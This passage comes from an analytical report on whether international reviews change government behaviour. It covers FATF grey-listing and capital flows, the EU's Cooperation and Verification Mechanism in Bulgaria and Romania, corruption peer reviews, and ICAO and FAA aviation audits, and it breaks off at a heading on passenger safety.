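Leaving out the economic figures changed the estimate little when the countries stayed the same. Adding the other countries shrank it, and neither of the two results from the larger samples is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate of −2.9 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. If that comparison is sound, it rules out an average fall of 14 percent but not a small one.

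A fall of 14 percent would also be surprisingly large. Case-Ruchala and Nance point out that the median fall in bank liabilities during the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was about 10 percent. They also looked at portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and found no consistent sign of harm from listing. In some versions of their analysis, less portfolio money left a country after FATF listed it.

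### What banks look at instead

To find out why banks might ignore the list, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people with experience of anti-money-laundering controls, including staff at companies that help banks check their customers. They held only seven interviews, mostly with people at Western institutions, but the answers are plausible. Banks use dozens or even hundreds of lists from different governments and organizations, and these often disagree. A compliance officer in a study by Amicelle and Jacobsen (2016) had 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page.

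Banks also learn little from a warning about a whole country when they can buy much better information. Specialist companies sell them software that profiles individual customers and the firms those customers own. One interviewee used such software to trace the business links between Yahya Jammeh, the former dictator of Gambia, and a house in Maryland.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for checking other banks before doing business with them. When Case-Ruchala and Nance studied it, nine of its 107 questions mentioned FATF, but none asked about the lists.

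Data on payments suggest that some banks do respond, despite these reasons not to. Collin and colleagues (2016) used monthly records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently. Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that foreign direct investment fell after grey-listing, by amounts that varied widely between countries.

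### Looking at the day of the announcement

Many of these comparisons may understate the effect of a listing because banks can react before it happens. An evaluation can be more than a year old by the time FATF lists the country, and a cautious bank can withdraw in the meantime. The "before" figure is then already low, so the comparison misses part of the fall.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to isolate the effect of FATF publishing its decision. Their first method compares a country's capital flows around the time of listing with the flows expected in its circumstances without the listing. An algorithm chooses which of many economic and financial conditions to control for, so the result depends less on the researchers' choices. Their second method is a regression discontinuity around the publication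 date.

With the first method, the estimated fall in inflows through banks and from foreign investors was 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive $130 million to $260 million less. The second method gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of listing. Outflows changed less, and less consistently.

Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 percent of the money they had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because rebuilding relationships with foreign banks is costly and takes longer than ending them.

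The comparison around the publication date accounts for slow trends, but a fall in world markets in the same week could be partly mistaken for an effect of listing. This is a risk because FATF updates its lists only three times a year, often for several countries at once. The comparison also leaves out anything banks did before publication, so the total cost of a bad evaluation may be larger than these figures.

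### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they sample different countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in countries that were more open to trade and foreign capital. An average over all listed countries could easily hide a real loss in these groups. The ten listed countries in Morse's analysis may have been unusually vulnerable, or their liabilities may have fallen for some other reason.

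The studies also measure different things. Bank liabilities are a stock of money built up over years and can take a long time to shrink, whereas inflows can stop within weeks. If a bank drops many small customers and keeps a few large ones, the number of payments falls sharply while their total value hardly changes. A loss equal to 2 percent of GDP is not comparable with a 14 percent fall in liabilities, because the first is a share of the whole economy and the second is a share of one kind of banking business.

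Much of the older research also used annual figures, which don't separate changes in the weeks after a listing from everything else that happened that year.

A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance also used a newer method that better handles countries joining the list at different times, and estimated a fall in quarterly liabilities of about 9 percent. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 26 percent, so the result doesn't confirm Morse's 14 percent but can't rule it out. They were cautious about these figures because FATF rarely listed more than a few countries at the same time.

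The evidence suggests that the average listed country is unlikely to lose a large amount of money. A moderate loss for open, poorer economies is more likely, and the studies with the most detailed data on payments and inflows support this.

### Could fear be enough?

Governments act as if the list were dangerous. They hire consultants to prepare for evaluations and change their laws to stay off it. One official said that the prospect of listing focused policymakers' attention like "a gun to the head".

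Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with the idea of a rational myth, from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977). Organizations often adopt a procedure because it looks rational and professional, and nobody checks whether it works. FATF has trained assessors and a handbook of nearly 200 pages, so governments assume that investors take its verdicts seriously, and they reform to avoid the harm they expect. Observers see the reforms and conclude that the list must be harmful, which strengthens the belief. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, may be a similar case. Many governments treat it as a cartel that sets the world oil price, although Jeff Colgan found that it can't.

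"Myth" is too strong a word given the 2026 results of Lagarda and Verastegui, who interpret their findings as support for market enforcement. If they are right, a finance minister in an open developing economy has good reason to worry about the grey list.

But their study shows only that money moves, and governments may still have reformed for other reasons. When a government changes its laws before FATF decides whether to list it, fear of losing money explains the timing better than actual losses do. That government may only have seen what happened to a neighbour. Real losses in a few countries could therefore produce reforms in many others, and money feared probably explains more reforms than money lost. Comparing listed countries with similar action plans would test this. If those that lost the most money finished first, actual losses would matter more than argued here.

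Governments may also expect too much from leaving the list. When Côte d'Ivoire came off it in October, allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reported that the exit could support its access to international financing, banking services and foreign investment. By Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates, only some of the lost money would return.

### Monaco's 28 months on the list

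Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024. Its action plan dealt largely with the proceeds of crimes committed elsewhere, including income tax fraud. The government had to seize more suspicious property at home and ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets. It also had to give more resources to prosecutors, investigating judges and its financial intelligence unit, which analyzes reports of suspicious transactions. Courts had to impose penalties that would deter money laundering.

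In June 2026, FATF judged that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. This decision was preliminary because assessors still had to visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on October 30, and the European Commission dropped it from the EU's list in December.

These reforms alone don't show whether Monaco's banks had lost business or its ministers only feared they would. Lagarda and Verastegui's results don't settle the question either, because Monaco's wealth suggests a smaller loss while its heavy dependence on foreign money suggests a larger one.

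Côte d'Ivoire took two years to get off the list, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. Haiti is still on it after more than five, and FATF acknowledges the country's difficult social, economic and security situation. The management theory explains Haiti's case better than market enforcement does, because a government that can't keep its courts running won't complete an action plan faster if it becomes more afraid of losing investors.

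### New laws and laundered money

Besides passing laws, Monaco's authorities made more requests, seized more property and punished more offences, which counts as compliance. These figures measure what officials did, but not how much criminal money still passes through Monaco. An increase in seizures could even mean that more of it is arriving.

The studies of capital flows also do not show that laundering fell. Lagarda and Verastegui say explicitly that their findings are not about whether the controls reduce money laundering or other crimes. When inflows drop, some of the missing money may be criminal, but some may be wages that migrants send home or payments for exports. Earlier studies found that money sometimes flowed into countries after a listing. One explanation is that people looking for weak controls use the list to find them.

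Laws against money laundering depend on private firms to enforce them. A launderer often needs a shell company, which does no real business and can hide who owns an account or a house. Firms that sell such companies are supposed to find out who the real owner will be. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports field experiments around the world that tested whether they do. The researchers posed as customers whose requests should have aroused suspicion, and recorded which firms offered to help anyway.

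Many firms were willing to break FATF's rules, and those in the leading financial centres were among the worst offenders. In some messages, the supposed customer mentioned FATF by name while asking for a service that would break its rules, but this had no significant effect on whether firms replied or followed the rules. Ignorance of FATF's standards is not a good explanation, because these messages mentioned them. Findley and colleagues point to self-interest, since a firm that asks too many questions loses the sale.

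This is ceremonial compliance by firms, and states can do it too. Azinge-Egbiri (2021) found that some listed countries in sub-Saharan Africa made a show of complying with FATF's standards while doing little about illicit finance. A country can therefore lose investment, pass the laws FATF wants and leave the list, while someone with money to hide can still buy a company there without proving who they are.

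## What did EU monitoring achieve in Bulgaria and Romania after they had joined?

The European Union lost its strongest means of pressure on Bulgaria and Romania when it admitted them on January 1, 2007. Governments will do a great deal to join, and Bulgaria had even agreed to close old nuclear reactors, but the EU can't expel a member. Both countries joined with serious corruption and unfinished court reforms, so the EU kept monitoring them. They are therefore a good test of what monitoring reports can achieve after a government has received the main reward.

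The European Commission created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism in December 2006, less than three weeks before Bulgaria and Romania joined. The Commission's *Establishing a mechanism for cooperation and verification of progress in Romania* (2006) justifies it by the need for EU countries to trust each other's legal systems. They carry out each other's arrest warrants and court judgments, so corrupt courts in one country are a problem for all the others.

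Romania had four benchmarks. It had to make its courts more transparent and efficient, set up an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest, investigate high-level corruption without political bias, and fight corruption in local government. Bulgaria had six. Three concerned the courts, and one of those required changing the constitution to make the judiciary independent and accountable. The other three covered high-level corruption, corruption at the borders and in local government, and organized crime.

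Each government reported on its progress, and Commission officials checked its account with experts, other institutions and civic groups. The Commission published its findings twice a year at first and about once a year after 2012. It had promised to end the mechanism once a country had met all its benchmarks.

The mechanism did include a formal penalty. Under safeguard clauses in the accession treaty, the Commission could let other members stop recognizing Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions. It considered this in July 2008, when it published a very critical report on Bulgaria, but decided that support would work better than sanctions. The clauses expired unused at the end of 2009 (Gateva 2016, *On different tracks*).

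### The same monitoring, different results

Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate, a specialized prosecution service, became the mechanism's best-known success. The table shows how many defendants received final sentences in its cases. The figures up to 2015 come from the news site CursDeGuvernare, the figure for 2016 from Romania Insider's *Almost 1,300 people indicted for corruption in Romania in 2016*, and the last two from the National Anticorruption Directorate's *Summary of 2018 Activity Report* (2018).

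| Year | Defendants with final sentences | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 155 | Romania prepares to join |
| 2010 | 154 | Fourth year of monitoring |
| 2015 | 973 | Third year under chief prosecutor Laura Codruța Kövesi |
| 2016 | 880 | Political attacks on the directorate intensify |
| 2017 | 713 | The government starts to reverse reforms |
| 2018 | 584 | The president dismisses Kövesi |

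The directorate prosecuted politicians from all the main parties. Courts sent former prime minister Adrian Năstase, a Social Democrat, to prison in 2012 and convicted the brother of the centre-right president Traian Băsescu in 2016. During Kövesi's five years in charge, prosecutors sent 14 current or former ministers and 53 members of parliament to trial, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's anticorruption department sends 68 officials to court in 5 years* (2018).

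The timing makes it hard to credit the monitoring with all of this. Romania gave the directorate the power to investigate members of parliament in March 2006, when the EU could still delay its entry. Final sentences were no more common after four years of monitoring than before it began, but they rose more than sixfold in the next five years, as the directorate gained experience and trials became shorter. Monitoring may have protected the directorate while it developed, but the threat of delayed membership probably did more to secure its powers.

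Bulgaria also created new bodies, including an asset forfeiture commission, an anti-corruption centre and a specialized criminal court. But *Bulgaria and Romania's EU Accession* (Bechev, 2020) found that no prominent Bulgarian politician, official or business person had received a lasting conviction. A court sentenced former interior minister Tsvetan Tsvetanov in 2014, but an appeals court acquitted him a year later. Another court acquitted a former defence minister whose arrest had been televised.

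Bechev blames the structure of the Bulgarian judiciary, which includes prosecutors as well as judges. The Prosecutor General serves for seven years, controls every prosecutor below him and strongly influences the council that governs the courts. In 2003, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court ruled that only a specially elected Grand National Assembly could overhaul this system. The people the reforms would have weakened were therefore well placed to block them. The European Commission's *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2008) already described ceremonial compliance, with institutions and procedures that "look good on paper but do not produce results in practice".

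### When a critical report changed a law

The strongest evidence that a report had an effect of its own comes from Romania in 2010. Romania had set up the National Integrity Agency to meet its second benchmark. The agency could investigate officials' wealth and have unexplained assets seized. In April, the Constitutional Court declared many of the agency's activities unconstitutional. The press reported that the agency was investigating seven of the court's nine judges.

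In July, the Commission published a very critical report saying Romania was breaking the commitments it had made on joining. In August, parliament voted to restore the agency, though with weaker powers. *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (Vachudova and Spendzharova, 2012) notes that observers widely saw the vote as a direct result of EU pressure. The Commission was later more cautious, writing in *On Progress in Romania under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2017) that it was unclear whether Romania would have passed the new law without outside pressure.

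The safeguard clauses had expired by then, and no government had yet publicly made Romania's entry to the Schengen area depend on the reports. That makes a hidden sanction less likely, although Romania was already hoping to join Schengen and its leaders may have expected difficulty getting in. Băsescu had also won office by promising to fight corruption, so the Commission had an ally in the president.

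Other reports had much less effect. In 2007, soon after Romania joined, its prime minister dismissed Monica Macovei, the justice minister whom EU governments most admired, and the early monitoring reports did not lead to her reinstatement.

A more serious reversal began when the end of monitoring was in sight. On January 18, 2017, a new Romanian government published draft decrees that would have pardoned some people convicted of corruption and changed the law on abuse of office. A week later, the Commission listed twelve remaining recommendations and said that carrying them out would be enough to end the monitoring, unless Romania clearly reversed its progress.

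Over the next two years, Romania reversed some of it. The government changed the laws on judges and prosecutors and created a special section to investigate offences by magistrates. The directorate had to hand over 275 cases to this section. President Klaus Iohannis dismissed Kövesi in July 2018, which Bechev attributes to the government's anger at corruption investigations. In November, the Commission added eight recommendations to its original twelve, but it still reported backtracking in 2019.

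The directorate's indictments fell from 381 in 2017 to 196 in 2018. It gave several reasons, including the new laws, a shortage of prosecutors and a decline in complaints that had begun before 2017. Prosecutions later recovered, and the directorate sent 317 cases to trial in 2021, according to figures published by ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission. By June 2021, under a different government, the European Commission was reporting a renewed commitment to reform in Romania. The same monitoring mechanism was in force throughout, so the change of government explains the recovery better than the Commission's reports do.

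### The money Bulgaria lost

On July 23, 2008, the European Commission published the critical monitoring report on Bulgaria and a second report, *On the Management of EU-funds in Bulgaria* (2008), which dealt with fraud. The head of the national road fund had allegedly signed contracts with a relative's construction firm, and police had arrested two of the fund's officials for taking bribes. The Commission had already interrupted €144 million in road funding. It now stopped two government agencies from signing new contracts, which affected another €250 million, and kept some farm payments frozen.

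The legal basis for these decisions was the EU's spending rules, which apply to every member. The Commission had no power to withhold funds from a country for missing a benchmark. *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference* (Sedelmeier and Lacatus, 2019) therefore argues that the freeze was not a sanction under the mechanism, but accepts that it may have looked like one. The reports came out on the same day, and DW's *Funding Freeze* (2008) reported that payments would resume once Bulgaria took action against corruption and organized crime.

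Even before the two reports came out, the government had appointed a deputy prime minister to oversee EU funds and replaced several officials. It still lost €220 million in November because the Commission did not renew the agencies' accreditation. The freeze became an election issue. In surveys, the share of Bulgarians who wanted the government to make fighting corruption a top priority rose from 35.6 percent in 2004 to 64.7 percent in 2008. The Socialist-led coalition lost the 2009 election to a new party, GERB, which had campaigned against corruption.

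GERB barred senior officials from the boards of civic groups, through which some had been obtaining public grants, and made public contracts more transparent. The Commission released the blocked funds after a favourable report in July 2010. Vachudova and Spendzharova saw further evidence of change in a court's decision in May 2010 to sentence the businessman Mario Nikolov to 12 years in prison for fraud involving €7.5 million of EU money. But Bechev reports that the courts eventually found Nikolov not guilty.

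The loss of money probably helped change Bulgaria's government, and it improved the handling of EU funds. It did not change what happened in the courts. Ministers could replace the head of a paying agency in weeks, but they had no such power over judges and prosecutors.

### A reward that depended on other governments

The Schengen area gave the mechanism another source of leverage. A country can join only if all existing members agree, and in December 2010 France and Germany said publicly that Bulgaria and Romania should wait until they had made irreversible progress against corruption. The Netherlands later asked for at least two positive monitoring reports. The Commission objected, because Schengen has its own technical conditions and both countries had met them.

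Vachudova and Spendzharova thought that linking the mechanism to Schengen entry made it more effective, because voters in both countries wanted to travel without passport checks. Bulgaria's government promised to work harder, and Romania's government drafted an anti-corruption strategy that the Commission liked. But they were writing little more than a year after the link began, and their own examples include a failure in July 2011, when Bulgaria's parliament rejected a law that would have made it easier to seize criminal assets, even though Schengen entry was at stake.

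Sedelmeier and Lacatus interviewed officials, civic groups and journalists in Romania, who broadly agreed that the link had not made the mechanism more effective. If anything, it let the government dismiss criticism as unfair. Romania's foreign minister had responded to the French and German letter by saying the country might leave the mechanism.

Comparing the two countries also suggests that the link to Schengen entry was not decisive. Both faced it from the same date, yet convictions rose steeply in Romania while Bulgaria made little progress. The prospect of joining Schengen may have helped Romanian reformers, but it wasn't enough where the judiciary resisted.

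Good performance also failed to bring the reward. Romania received favourable reports for several years but remained outside the Schengen area. In November 2022 the Commission declared that Romania had met all its benchmarks, and a few weeks later Austria blocked its entry because of migration. Governments have less reason to meet a condition if they may not get the reward for doing so.

### Why scholars disagree about the mechanism

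Most studies of the mechanism have called it a failure. Some scholars argue the Commission assessed the two countries without really cooperating with them. Others say the Commission gave credit for token reforms, or that politicians adopted the fight against corruption as a slogan. Bechev calls the mechanism "both ineffective and obsolete".

Vachudova and Spendzharova were more favourable, arguing that the reports worked when the EU was also threatening to withhold something voters wanted, and when parties could win elections by fighting corruption. They thought Bulgaria had better prospects than Romania in 2012, because GERB had staked its reputation on reform while Romania's established parties were protecting each other. They predicted that corruption in Romania would deepen if the Social Democrats took power.

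Sedelmeier and Lacatus assessed the results using the monitoring reports from 2007 to 2015. They identified the Commission's demands on corruption and scored its comments on each from 0 (no progress) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation), which gave 600 scores. Romania's average rose to a high level by 2015, even though the Social Democrats had taken office in 2012. Bulgaria's rose only a little, and in 2014 and 2015 it was below its earlier best.

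The prediction about the Social Democrats fits the evidence better if we include later years, because from 2017 they led the governments that reversed reforms. But GERB did not keep its campaign promises, so electoral incentives do not explain what happened in Bulgaria well.

Sedelmeier and Lacatus looked for other differences that could explain Romania's lead. Public support for the EU was high in both countries, and their civic groups and media were about equally weak. The main difference was that Romania had built strong anti-corruption institutions. In their account, the mechanism created little by itself, but it made open attacks on those institutions harder for politicians, because Romanians respected the EU and civic groups could quote its reports. This is an example of domestic empowerment, and it would explain why the same reports achieved less in Bulgaria, which had fewer such institutions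 to protect.

The scores measure the Commission's opinion, which is a weakness because the Commission had an interest in showing that its mechanism worked. It also discussed the reports with both governments. But these influences would probably have raised both countries' scores, so they don't easily explain the gap between the two, and the conviction figures differ in the same direction.

The evidence that corruption fell is weak. Sedelmeier and Lacatus found a correlation of only about 0.3 between their scores and the World Bank's index of corruption control. After joining, Bulgaria and Romania averaged 97 percent of their 2007 performance on that index, compared with 99 percent for the eight post-communist countries that joined in 2004 and had no such monitoring. The index relies on perceptions, so a wave of arrests can make a country look more corrupt. Still, the mechanism's success in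 Romania was mostly in implementation and compliance, rather than in reducing corruption.

Critics and defenders of the mechanism disagree partly because critics tend to compare the two countries with what thorough reform would have achieved, while defenders compare them with what would have happened without monitoring. The mechanism did not transform either country, as critics say, but the events of 2010 suggest that Romania would have lost more without it.

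Bulgarian and Romanian politicians often objected to the EU's double standards. In Transparency International's 2011 ranking, where higher numbers mean more perceived corruption, Romania was 75th and Bulgaria 86th, but Greece was 80th and Italy 69th, and neither was monitored in this way. Croatia joined in 2013 without any such monitoring. But in a 2015 survey, 78 percent of Bulgarians and 73 percent of Romanians wanted the monitoring of their countries to continue.

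### How the benchmarks became binding law

Associations of judges and prosecutors challenged the Romanian reforms of 2017 to 2019 in Romanian courts, citing the Commission's critical reports. The courts then asked the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, whether those reports had any legal force.

On May 18, 2021, in case C-83/19 and five others, the court held that the benchmarks had been binding on Romania since the day it joined (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice rules on a series of Romanian reforms*, 2021). The recommendations in the reports were not binding in the same way, but Romania had to take "due account" of them and avoid any measure that would undermine their purpose. A Romanian judge who found that a national law broke these obligations had to set it aside, even if the law was part of the constitution.

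This gave the mechanism a means of enforcement that did not depend on the Commission or other governments, because any judge hearing a suitable case could now apply the benchmarks against the Romanian state. But the Court of Justice did not strike down the reforms itself, and left Romanian courts to decide, for example, whether politicians could use the new section to put pressure on judges.

Romania's Constitutional Court had already taken a different view. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), it had stopped referring to the 2006 decision and held that parliament was free to legislate on the subjects the mechanism covered. A Romanian judge could therefore receive conflicting instructions from two higher courts.

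The Commission also made little use of its stronger position. *The End of the CVM* (Marini, 2023) cites an adviser to the Court of Justice who observed that Romania did not seem to have followed the recommendations in the 2021 report, and that the Commission had not taken Romania to court. The ruling came 14 years after monitoring began and just over two years before it formally ended.

### After the monitoring stopped

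The Commission stopped monitoring Bulgaria in October 2019 and Romania in November 2022. Politics influenced the timing for Bulgaria. At a party event in Sofia in 2014, Jean-Claude Juncker promised that if he became Commission president, he would stop the monitoring of Bulgaria by the end of his term, and he did so just before leaving office. A year later, the European Parliament disagreed with the decision, finding that the rule of law in Bulgaria had deteriorated and that the country still had no record of convictions for high-level corruption.

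Both countries had promised to finish a few reforms before the European Commission formally closed the mechanism. The Commission's *Closing of the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2023) records when they did so. Bulgaria passed a law to make its Prosecutor General accountable in May 2023, three and a half years after its last monitoring report. Romania's parliament revised the criminal codes on June 28, the same day its president wrote to the Commission about the country's progress. A week later, the Commission announced that it would close the mechanism.

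Conditionality typically produces reforms just before a decision, but the reward here was probably more than the end of monitoring. Both laws were also commitments in the countries' plans for spending money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. For Bulgaria in particular, the money is a better explanation than monitoring, which had been inactive since 2019.

The Commission repealed the mechanism on September 15, 2023, with effect from October. An annual rule-of-law report covering every EU member has replaced it. This addresses the complaint about double standards, but Marini points out that the annual report isn't legally binding, so national judges can't apply it as they could the benchmarks.

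In December 2023, soon after monitoring ended, Bulgaria's parliament amended the constitution to reduce the Prosecutor General's power and reorganize the council that governs the courts. The Constitutional Court annulled the central parts of the amendments in July 2024. In Romania, thousands of people protested in December 2025 after a documentary in which judges and prosecutors described pressure from their superiors. Neither event shows that ending monitoring made things worse, since Bulgaria's judiciary had blocked similar changes during monitoring.

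The EU has also granted its other rewards. Both countries joined Schengen for air and sea travel in March 2024 and for land travel in January 2025, and Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. The EU can still withhold money when weak courts or corruption put its budget at risk, but it will make the last payments from its recovery fund at the end of 2026.

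## Do reviews backed by sanctions achieve more than reviews backed by reputation alone?

Losing EU money changed how Bulgaria's ministries handled grants, but not how its courts handled corruption. Other reviews backed by sanctions have had similar results. Governments seem to pass laws and finish action plans sooner when they stand to lose money or access. There is much less evidence that sanctions change the everyday work of inspectors and prosecutors, or that they reduce the problem under review.

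### From no consequence to loss of access

The word "sanctions" can hide large differences in what a government risks.

| What follows a bad review | Example |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | The UN corruption review, which does not systematically check progress |
| Publication | The UN aviation agency's safety audits |
| Repeat review | The OECD bribery group's repeat evaluations |
| A public list that markets may act on | FATF's grey list |
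| Loss of funds or access | American limits on airlines from countries with weak safety oversight |

Publication and repeat reviews threaten a government's reputation and take up its officials' time. Only the measure in the last row is a sanction in the strict sense. The grey list falls in between, because FATF doesn't ask for a penalty but banks may impose one anyway. Even publication can be too risky for some subjects. ICAO, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, publishes its safety audits but keeps its security audits confidential, because published weaknesses could help attackers.

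Comparing FATF with the Universal Periodic Review doesn't show how much sanctions matter, because the two differ in other ways. FATF asks finance ministries for banking laws, while the Universal Periodic Review, which covers human rights, may ask a government to restrain the police who keep it in power. FATF also has more powerful backers. It is more informative to compare FATF with its own past, corruption reviews with each other, and two ways of judging aviation safety.

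### FATF before and after its lists

FATF relied on peer pressure among its own members from 1989 until 2000, when it began to list other countries as "non-cooperative". According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, members chose countries to review based on their own experience, judged each country's laws against 25 criteria and discussed a draft report with its government. They examined 47 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001 and listed 23. By October 2006, FATF had taken all 23 off the list.

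Some states faced countermeasures as well as embarrassment. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people and 400 offshore banks, was the first, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*. In December 2001, FATF announced that its members would watch and report transactions with Nauru more closely, and that stronger measures could follow.

This record suggests that listed governments changed their rules until FATF was satisfied. But it doesn't show that listing achieved more than peer pressure had, because FATF used the two on different governments. Before 2000, FATF's members had reviewed each other, while none of the 15 jurisdictions on the first list belonged to FATF at the time. The attacks of September 11, 2001 also made governments take terrorist financing more seriously, whether or not they were listed.

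Today's lists have a similar record. Maslen (2023), in *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, reports that FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions by June 2023 and 72 of them had since made the reforms it required. Some governments legislate before FATF decides whether to list them. South Africa had a year to improve after a poor evaluation in 2021 and passed a broad law on financial crime in December 2022, but FATF still put it on the grey list.

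Listed countries also get help. Their officials meet one of four regional groups three times a year to report progress, and can ask experts there for guidance (FATF, 2025). Some of the 72 countries may therefore have reformed partly because they learned how to.

A country that completes its plan may still be listed again, as Uganda was. After FATF listed it in 2013, Uganda set up a financial intelligence authority and passed laws and regulations on money laundering and terrorism. FATF removed it in November 2017 but listed it again in February 2020, after an evaluation rated it non-compliant on 21 of the 40 Recommendations. Those ratings mostly concern laws and formal powers, so either the first reforms left large gaps or FATF had begun to ask for more. Uganda has since left the list again.

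### Three corruption reviews that cannot punish

*The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen, 2018) compares the OECD bribery group, the UN corruption review and GRECO, the Council of Europe's corruption review. None of them can impose sanctions, but they differ in how much pressure they can put on states.

GRECO resembles the OECD group in that its members discuss each report together, the reviewed state can't block adoption, and a state that does too little faces a special non-compliance procedure. But GRECO needs the state's consent to publish the full report. In the UN review, states don't discuss individual country reports at their joint meetings, and the reviewers' visit is optional.

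Jongen received 272 survey responses from officials involved in the reviews and interviewed 45 people. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable:

| | OECD group | GRECO | UN review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Mutual learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Accurate picture of performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
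| Freedom from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |

Officials felt the least pressure in the UN review, which Jongen attributes mainly to its lack of joint discussion and follow-up. A delegate who attended both the OECD and UN reviews said that at the UN "there will be a report with recommendations, but that's it". So a review can become more demanding without any power to punish.

Officials gave all three reviews almost the same score for learning. Those in the OECD group felt the most pressure and still thought they learned about as much as the others did, which is some evidence against the view that pressure ruins candour. But they were rating their own meetings, and none of them faced a loss of money or access. Learning scores for the UN review also varied by region. African delegates gave it 3.20, while Western European delegates, many of whom also attend the stricter reviews, gave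 it 2.50.

Pressure seems to encourage delegates to protect each other. A recommendation that the OECD group or GRECO gives to one state becomes a standard for later reviews, so delegates have a reason to oppose recommendations that their own governments would find hard to carry out. Several admitted to going easy on neighbours or on states with similar legal systems. Some officials also thought the United States had too much influence in the OECD group, though others credited American involvement with enabling the group to put real pressure on laggards.

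Some African and Asian delegates defended the UN review's mildness. They said that a government is more likely to act on a report it helped to write, and that fewer states would join a stricter review. Jongen did not measure compliance, so the study can't show whether they are right.

### Aviation audits with and without a penalty

Two aviation programs assess the same kind of performance but attach different consequences to it. ICAO has audited governments' oversight of aviation since 1999. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign governments. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the same eight elements as ICAO, from aviation law to the resolution of safety problems. Both programs are external monitoring, since ICAO sends its own teams and the FAA decides its ratings alone.

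A government that does badly in an ICAO audit faces publicity, and a public warning if it leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. At first, governments could avoid the publicity by withholding consent. By the end of 2006, only 87 of 189 member states had let ICAO post excerpts from their audits, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

Early in the American program, only 6 of the 15 countries that FAA inspectors had visited met international standards, according to *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The other nine lacked basics such as inspectors, regulations and training.

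A country that fails now goes into Category 2. According to *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011), its airlines then can't start flying to the United States, and those that already do can't expand or change their service. American airlines must also immediately stop selling seats on those airlines' flights as their own. A country that has an air safety agreement with the United States but won't admit inspectors within 60 days fails automatically.

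John Barbagallo, who managed the FAA's international programs, told a symposium in 2010 that the assessments had "pulled more than 100 countries up into compliance" because they had "teeth". That figure is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own ratings. The agency had assessed 102 countries, 22 were then in Category 2, and some of the other 80 must have met the standards from the start.

Some individual cases fit the claim better. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in 2021 and regained it in September 2023 (Flight Safety Foundation, *Safety News*, 2023). But we can't tell from one country's recovery how long the same reforms would have taken after a critical ICAO audit alone.

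### Laws improved more than inspections

ICAO's audits show which parts of a safety system governments improve. Auditors use up to 790 questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it does satisfactorily. A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory results scores 70 percent. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives these averages for 159 states:

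| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Agencies and their resources | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Staff qualifications and training | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
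| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores for the first five elements, which set up the system, rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the last three, which show whether officials use it. In western and central Africa, the score for regulations rose from 55 to 78 percent, while the score for resolving safety problems rose only from 29 to 36 percent.

Audit results can also get worse. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved by an average of 21 points and 39, nearly half, had declined by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits help, but there is no comparison with states that had no audit.

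The scores also don't show what reputation achieves by itself. The EU bans unsafe airlines from its airspace and uses ICAO's audits as one source of evidence, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. In December 2024 it had bans on 100 airlines from 15 countries because of poor government oversight (European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024)). A government that improves after an ICAO audit may therefore be trying to avoid a European ban or an American downgrade. One way to separate this motive from concern about reputation would be to compare states whose airlines fly to Europe or the United States with similar states whose airlines don't.

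### Are passengers safer?

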